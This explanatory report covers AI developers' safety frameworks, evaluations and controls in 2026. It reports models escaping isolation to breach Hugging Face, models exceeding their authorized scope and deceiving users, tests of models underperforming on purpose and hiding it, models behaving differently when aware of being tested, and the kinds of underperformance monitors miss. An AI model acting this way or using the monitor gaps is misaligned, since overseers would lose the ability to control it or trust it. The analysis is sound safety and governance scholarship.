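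The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. It lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the decrease was statistically significant in 16. When they repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again accounted for most of the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th. An auditor therefore can't assume the same names will matter for every model.

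Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, even though their behavior still changed.

The study measured how likely Claude thought it was to solve hard problems, not how many it solved, so it doesn't show that models deliberately fail capability tests. The results are more worrying for tests of safeguards, because a well-known safety researcher who checks whether a model refuses a request may get a different answer than an ordinary user would. Having an unknown employee run the test would reduce the problem but might not remove it, since the invented people with AI employers had smaller effects in the same direction.

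### Proposed remedies

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. Others could then see which tools and techniques a developer had not tried. But a full account of how to bring out a dangerous ability could be dangerous too, so developers would have to share some details only with trusted assessors.

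Developers can also test as a capable attacker would. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testing without safety mechanisms, with at least basic fine-tuning, and with some allowance for later improvements. But a developer can only guess at techniques that nobody has invented yet. The guess matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds a better technique. A developer that keeps the weights private can monitor how people use the model, test it again and restrict access.

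Detecting deliberate underperformance requires other methods. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of it, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances that the results were not misleading. METR concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. OpenAI's results with Astra a year later suggest that reading a model's reasoning is no longer enough, and OpenAI called for auditing techniques that do more than this.

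More realistic tests are another option. Zhong and colleagues point out that many tests use invented names and companies, so they may miss behavior that depends on real ones. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't appear to recognize that anyone is checking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, also quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, as objecting that sampling ordinary use doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. A developer that relied on such sampling to find dangerous abilities might learn of one only after people had started using it.

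## Controls on training, internal use and release

Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, so developers need controls that still work when a model is more capable than expected. During training, developers isolate the model from the internet, protect its weights and monitor what it does. Before employees use the model in their own work, developers review its behavior and limit what it can access. At release, they add filters and decide who may use which abilities.

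Early frameworks focused on release. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds. In July 2026, models running inside OpenAI caused harm outside the company, and controls on training and internal use became much more important.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused staff access to an unreleased model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

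The next day, OpenAI reported a more serious incident. During a test of hacking ability, two of its models had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally, was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

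METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the breach. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 1,200 copies of the models, each in a separate environment, worked together through a message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company failed to act on warning signs. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

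The incident showed that removing a model's safeguards lets a developer measure its abilities better but also makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the breach, which would mean that its internal test put Hugging Face at greater risk than customers' use of those products did.

The Critical threshold was also a poor indicator of where the danger was. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, below Critical, so its framework did not yet require safeguards during the model's development.

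Internal use carries other risks. Transformer points out that employees often work with versions of a model that don't refuse requests, which a malicious insider or an intruder could misuse. Models also write much of the code for their successors (over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June, according to the company), so a misaligned model could quietly sabotage research.

### Isolation and monitoring during training

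After the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

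OpenAI now isolates models in layers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates it from the underlying computer, and an outer perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out, which tests the layers.

Isolation failed again on September 20, when a research model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this time monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

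Monitoring starts with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Once they decide to stop a job, a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds. Output also stops if that system fails.

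A serious breach could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors first detect it. That would have been fast enough to prevent the July breach of Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the records of that incident through its new monitoring system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the new system with that incident in mind, so the September breach is better evidence that it works.

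Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation that the monitored models use. It is better at catching attacks, which leave visible traces, than deliberate wrong answers, which look much like honest mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the company told Astra to attack a decoy target. Monitors that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. In another test, OpenAI told the model to give wrong answers on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which sees more than the reasoning, caught almost none from either model.

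### Protecting the weights

Filters and monitoring are no use against someone who has stolen the weights, so frameworks pair safeguards against misuse with security for the weights.

Several developers describe this security with levels that the research organization RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level names the attackers that the security should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers |
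|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND considered level 5 out of reach at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Google uses RAND's levels in its framework, and Rijo reported in 2026 that Google had raised the level for three types of dangerous AI to 2+. Anthropic's 2025 policy had its own scale, whose third level covered criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not state programs that targeted Anthropic specifically.

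The system card doesn't give a security level, but it lists OpenAI's security measures: encrypted copies of the weights, tighter access controls, limits on outgoing data, and programs to detect intruders and disloyal employees. An outsider can't tell from this list which attackers the measures would stop. A security level is more informative, but only if someone has tested whether the company meets it.

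Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are large. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a thief can send out 100 megabytes a second, the theft takes less than three hours. If the developer limits unusual traffic to one megabyte a second, it takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit helps much less against an insider who can carry the weights out on a disk.

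### Before employees get access

OpenAI now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A model can have access to far more systems in internal deployment than in research. According to IT之家, employees can let it use the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. Because a sandbox no longer contains the model at this stage, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behavior, limits on its permissions and monitoring.

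Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before allowing wider access to it as a coding agent, and monitored every internal use that involved tools. Before restoring limited access to the long-running model it had withdrawn in July, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

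Most of this goes beyond what OpenAI has promised in the document it wrote to comply with California and EU law. According to that document, OpenAI's process covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Anthropic's policy deals with internal models mainly through reporting, such as the analysis it must publish within 30 days of finding that one is significantly riskier. Reporting tells outsiders about unreleased models, but it can't contain a model, since the Hugging Face incident went from escape to breach in less than two days. A review before employees get access can prevent harm, but outsiders have to trust that the company did it properly. The two approaches would work better together. Anthropic needs containment as much as OpenAI does, since CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over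 safety concerns* notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

GPT-6 Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI was assessing it while dealing with the aftermath.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test the model's hacking ability before release. On August 18, many workloads were still on hold.

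On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model.

Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests by OpenAI and by Irregular, an outside security company:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
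| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | Analyze programs without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI considers this score inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another that it remembered. It scored 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

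The strongest evidence for the designation came from OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard tools, but didn't suggest where to look. Astra found previously unknown flaws and took control of the computer running the browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

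Irregular's results were less alarming. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had run Astra at its highest effort setting with up to 64 helper agents, so elicitation may explain part of the difference. Even so, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and a company looking for a reason to stay below it could have cited Irregular's results.

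OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted what most users could do with it. At launch, the model helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws and refused to build attacks. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions and planned to follow with a vetted-access program, Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic had restricted release more strictly in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive security work. An attacker who could defeat the model's filters would still have needed an account. But most software maintainers could not use the model to protect their software.

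### Why OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI argued that its safeguards had to stop both malicious users and harmful actions that Astra might take on its own. Its scenarios for severe harm included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

OpenAI relied on several layers of safeguards against malicious users. It trained Astra to refuse if, for example, someone with an ordinary account asks it to exploit an unknown flaw in a program. A fast classifier also checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology and, if so, passes it to a slower reasoning model that blocks dangerous answers. In higher-risk settings, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through for a separate check. If the user keeps trying, OpenAI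 may apply stricter filters, restrict the account or ban it.

OpenAI cited several results for these layers. Previously successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) did not produce successful attacks on ExploitBench. Automated searches found some new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. Four private companies hired to find serious jailbreaks reported none that met OpenAI's criteria.

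To test for the second danger, OpenAI modeled a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks with a tempting target nearby that it was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. As a backup, OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in its public products and can automatically stop most suspicious tasks, though for some requests it can only send an alert.

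These results are encouraging but not conclusive. A week after release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being in a test in 8.8% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its good behavior may be specific to tests.

The main objection is that OpenAI made the decision itself. It wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group of employees makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Irregular, SecureBio and UK AISI supplied evidence but had no power to stop the release. The full report on the safeguards is confidential because parts of it could help attackers.

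OpenAI's designation of Astra seems credible because the company applied its highest rating to a model it wanted to sell, delayed parts of the work and published unfavorable results, including Astra's greater ability to evade monitoring. Its judgment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is harder to trust. OpenAI did not publish what level of risk would have been too high, so outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to withhold the model.

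### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor.

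According to Jain, a lazy model that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that persists is more likely to go beyond what the user authorized. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, not because it had reached a capability threshold. The company had published no numerical limit on deception or overreach, so the same model might have passed under a different head of safety systems.

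### What a safety case must show

OpenAI also began to require safety cases in 2026. A useful one breaks a broad claim into smaller claims that people can test. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an example from Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI signed up in November to assess its models. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

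1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

A developer might use these claims to argue that a new model is safe for employees to use. To support the first claim, it has to search its training tasks for ones a model could pass by cheating. The Hugging Face incident illustrates why, since the models broke into another company to score well on a test. To support the second, it needs tests like OpenAI's trap, which give the model a real opportunity and motive to misbehave, and evidence that the model did not recognize them as tests.

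The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose the developer's monitoring checks 50,000 internal tasks and finds no attempts at subversion. If the monitoring catches every attempt, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.006%, or one task in 17,000. If it catches only one attempt in ten, the limit is ten times higher, about one task in 1,700. At 10,000 tasks a day, that could mean up to six attempts a day instead of less than one. A developer that doesn't know how many attempts its monitoring misses can conclude very little from finding none.

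OpenAI's results for Astra would therefore support a safety case's claim that monitoring would detect an obvious attack, but not a claim that it would detect deliberate underperformance. The developer could improve the monitoring, or narrow the claim and keep the model away from work where subtle sabotage would matter, such as safety research. A good safety case reveals such gaps before the model is in use. But a company may write the case after deciding to proceed and look only for supporting evidence, which is one reason to have outsiders examine it.

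### How well filters and vetted access hold

Developers have much better evidence about refusals and filters than about vetting. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals without filters, using prompts that other AI models had written to get past safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biology prompts, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol 10.3%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models, but half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training.

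SecureBio got a lower figure when it tested Astra with safeguards. The model refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so the stronger protection blocked more legitimate requests. The 17% of requests that it should have refused but didn't varied in how dangerous they were, so not all of them were serious failures.

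Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. If a filter then blocked 95% of what got through (an invented figure), the chance per attempt would fall to about 0.4%, but an attacker who could try 100 times would still have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI banned the account after ten attempts, that chance would be about 4%. Account checks therefore matter a great deal, as long as the attacker can't open new accounts.

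Real attempts are not independent, because a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, might defeat both the refusals and the filter, and the attacker could then reuse it. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

A single safeguard failure also matters more in some fields than in others. OpenAI reasons that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with many steps, so one answer that gets past the safeguards is not enough. In cybersecurity, one working attack on widely used software could do great damage by itself.

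Vetted access deliberately removes some of these protections. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack for ordinary users, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent. The protection then depends on whether OpenAI has vetted the right people and whether they keep their accounts secure. OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security, continues to monitor them and still blocks the most dangerous requests. It has published no figures on how often an impostor gets through the vetting or a thief takes over a vetted account, so nobody outside the company can say how well these safeguards work.

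### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of these controls, and securing the weights no longer serves a purpose. The developer can't filter or monitor what people do with their copies, ban a user, limit a capability to vetted defenders, or stop a job that has gone wrong. Users can also train away the model's refusals, as with stolen weights.

The figures for Daybreak Blue give a rough idea of what would happen if OpenAI published Astra's weights. People it had never vetted could build attacks about as well as its vetted users can, because the difference between 2.4% and 92% reflects OpenAI's safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

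Phased rollout also stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights. In the earlier example, the invented company Larch could have found a weakness in Heron's filters after release and fixed it for every user within a day. If Larch had published the weights, each copy would keep the weaknesses it had at release. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to make sure the model is safe beforehand, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data and testing the model.

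Open release lets independent researchers study the model closely, users keep their data private, and small software projects look for flaws in their own code without applying to a company for permission. It may also add little risk if an equally capable model is already available for download, though that argument doesn't apply to the first open model with a given dangerous ability.

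## Who sets the thresholds and who can change them

OpenAI wrote the thresholds it applied to Astra and can change them. Every other developer with a safety framework also sets its own thresholds and can change them. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it allows them to publish new ones.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This procedure dates back to at least 2024, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The company doesn't have to give advance notice or ask for comments, so outsiders may not learn of a weaker commitment until it already applies.

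Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel are among those who can propose updates to the document the company wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI assesses that document at least once a year.

### How commitments have changed

Anthropic's published list of changes includes several commitments that the company changed after they became inconvenient. In 2024, after missing a testing deadline and failing to establish its 6× safety buffer, the company relaxed both requirements. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests, but would not automatically require stronger safeguards.

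In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard for that level no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees who might be able to steal the weights.

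These explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic has also added duties. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. But a developer that can amend its framework whenever it has trouble complying will rarely be out of compliance. The invented company Larch broke its own framework by releasing an upgraded version of Heron without repeating a test. If Larch had deleted that requirement a week earlier, the auditor would have found no deviation, even though Heron would have been no safer.

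### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that each crossed threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It wanted them to act because it expected the later safeguards to be too difficult for one company to achieve alone.

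When Anthropic announced version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, it judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. The policy had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The third hope had mostly failed. Anthropic's models had come so close to some thresholds that it could neither show nor rule out that they had crossed them. This uncertainty was enough reason for Anthropic to add its own safeguards but a weak argument for asking everyone else to do so. The federal government had also shown little interest in AI safety.

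Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that developers face a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The company acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

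The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
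| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's level 4 |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
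| Automated research | Carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, and improve alignment and safeguard tests | A strong argument that neither state-backed users nor insiders, up to the chief executive, would get significant help in causing a catastrophe |

The difference is largest in the last row. In November, Anthropic reported that it had met its AI research threshold. Under version 3.4 of the policy, meeting that threshold did not by itself commit the company to level 4 security or to a pause.

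Anthropic replaced the fixed higher levels with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In a Risk Report, it has to assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program do. By April 2, Anthropic had met two of its goals: launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is a fairly easy goal to meet, and the company then set more detailed goals for the projects.

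### The dispute over the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it as an improvement rather than a reluctant retreat. He argues that a rigid promise prevents bad decisions only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. If they didn't, it can force a company into burdensome measures that reduce risk only a little, and employees may then satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on resisting jailbreaks. He is less sure about its effect on security, where he thinks the focus on protecting weights may have drawn effort away from routine improvements.

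Karnofsky's case against the pause commitment rests on timing. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from state attackers by then without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting it about as severely. He thinks a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he doesn't want Anthropic committed to one.

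The old commitment was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers who reviewed the rewrite, trace the history of an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic nevertheless let people think it had bound itself to pause, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression.

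Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably as they studied it. They see three choices for a company in Anthropic's position: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but invoke the escape clause when it matters, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because invoking the clause would give the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They also value the reports on internal models and note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

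They still object that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than publishing an alarming report. They add that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. They also say Anthropic could have made promises that were easy to keep and didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. If the real problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

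The most damaging criticism is that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when the company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. The timing makes this worse, because Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after the difficult judgment on Opus 4.6. The new version removed the entry-level research threshold and the duty to make an affirmative case that the company had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports that made part of that case, so little changed immediately. But anyone deciding how much to rely on its current promises has to consider how it treated the earlier one.

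Karnofsky is probably right that the old policy distorted judgments about thresholds. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold that was hardest to assess, and it might have been slower to do so if the result had been a pause. The rewrite made Anthropic somewhat more candid, but it did so by removing the main consequence of crossing a threshold, so the declaration required little of the company.

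### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has kept a conditional version of the pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold, and there are two situations in which Anthropic would delay development or release:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay as long as necessary, unless it loses its lead.
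- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed the competitors' overall level of protection before going ahead.

Neither condition applies if Anthropic has a competitor close behind it and cannot establish that the competitor is careful. This will probably be the usual situation, because the lead on a broad index of capabilities has passed from one company to another about every seven weeks, and companies keep much of the evidence about their safeguards private. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

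OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

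The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely. But it still allows every careful developer to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, which is close to the outcome Anthropic fears. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, probably without seeing all of them.

### Adding little to a large total

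Both companies' policies let a developer defend a model by pointing to its small marginal risk. This defense works only in some cases. Suppose, for example, that up to five developers each release a model, and society would tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe each year.

In one version, each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by escaping control, so the chance of at least one catastrophe from n models is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. In the other version, a group of attackers can get the help it needs from any one of the models, and has an 8% chance of success once it does.

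| Models released | Total risk, separate dangers | Added by the latest model | Total risk, interchangeable models | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0 points | 8% | 8 points |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 8% | 0 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 1.9 points | 8% | 0 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 1.9 points | 8% | 0 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.8 points | 8% | 0 |

If the dangers are separate, five models together produce almost twice the tolerable risk of 5%. Yet any one developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce the total only to 7.8%, which is still too high. Three of the five would have to withdraw to bring the total below 5%. All five could also bring it to 4.9% by halving the risk from their own models.

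The reasoning fails completely when the models are interchangeable. Once all five are released, each developer can correctly say that its own model adds no risk, because attackers would use another, yet together the five have raised the risk by eight points. If four developers then install perfect filters, the risk remains 8%, and the fifth becomes responsible for all of it without having changed anything.

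Marginal risk is a fair measure of what one developer would achieve by stopping alone, but not of whether the total risk is tolerable. OpenAI's test for adjusting its safeguards has this weakness because, when a rival's unprotected model is already available to attackers, OpenAI could remove most of its own protection against them without meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

The calculation also assumes that competitors won't react. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, which suggests that they do. If one company's safeguards influence another's, the true effect of a decision to go ahead includes rivals' responses, and could be considerably larger than the small addition in the table.

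Anthropic's rules provide some protection against misuse of the marginal risk argument. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to existing risk. Readers could then challenge the argument, but they couldn't reject it.

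### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but on August 18 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the text dates from December 2023 and that, according to OpenAI, it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A framework that requires safeguards during development only after a model reaches the top level is badly suited to handling such underestimates.

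OpenAI assessed and released Astra, the model that had helped prompt the rewrite, under the existing framework. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework. It has changed its practice, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it will change its thresholds.

OpenAI has a good reason to revise the framework now, because Critical is the highest level and the framework gives no further guidance once a model reaches it. The next model may be much more capable. But OpenAI also has the most to gain from a higher threshold now. If the new definition of Critical required, say, attacks on a hundred hardened systems instead of "many", models like Astra might drop back to High, and OpenAI would no longer need safeguards during their development. OpenAI could largely settle whether the revision loosens the threshold by publishing how Astra would rate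 under both versions.

OpenAI has removed a danger from the framework before. Its April 2025 revision dropped persuasion, which the company decided to handle through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures may be sensible, but none includes a threshold at which the company must withhold a model.

### Grading frameworks and checking promises

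Outsiders can grade a framework as written, as a 2025 paper did for twelve companies, or check whether the company does what it promised. Because a grade measures only the promise, a company can raise its grade by promising more than it will do. A grader who rewarded firm commitments would have given Anthropic credit for its commitment to pause for more than two years, then withdrawn that credit when the company rewrote its framework in February 2026, although its safeguards were the same the day before and the day after. Scores are most useful for finding what a framework leaves out.

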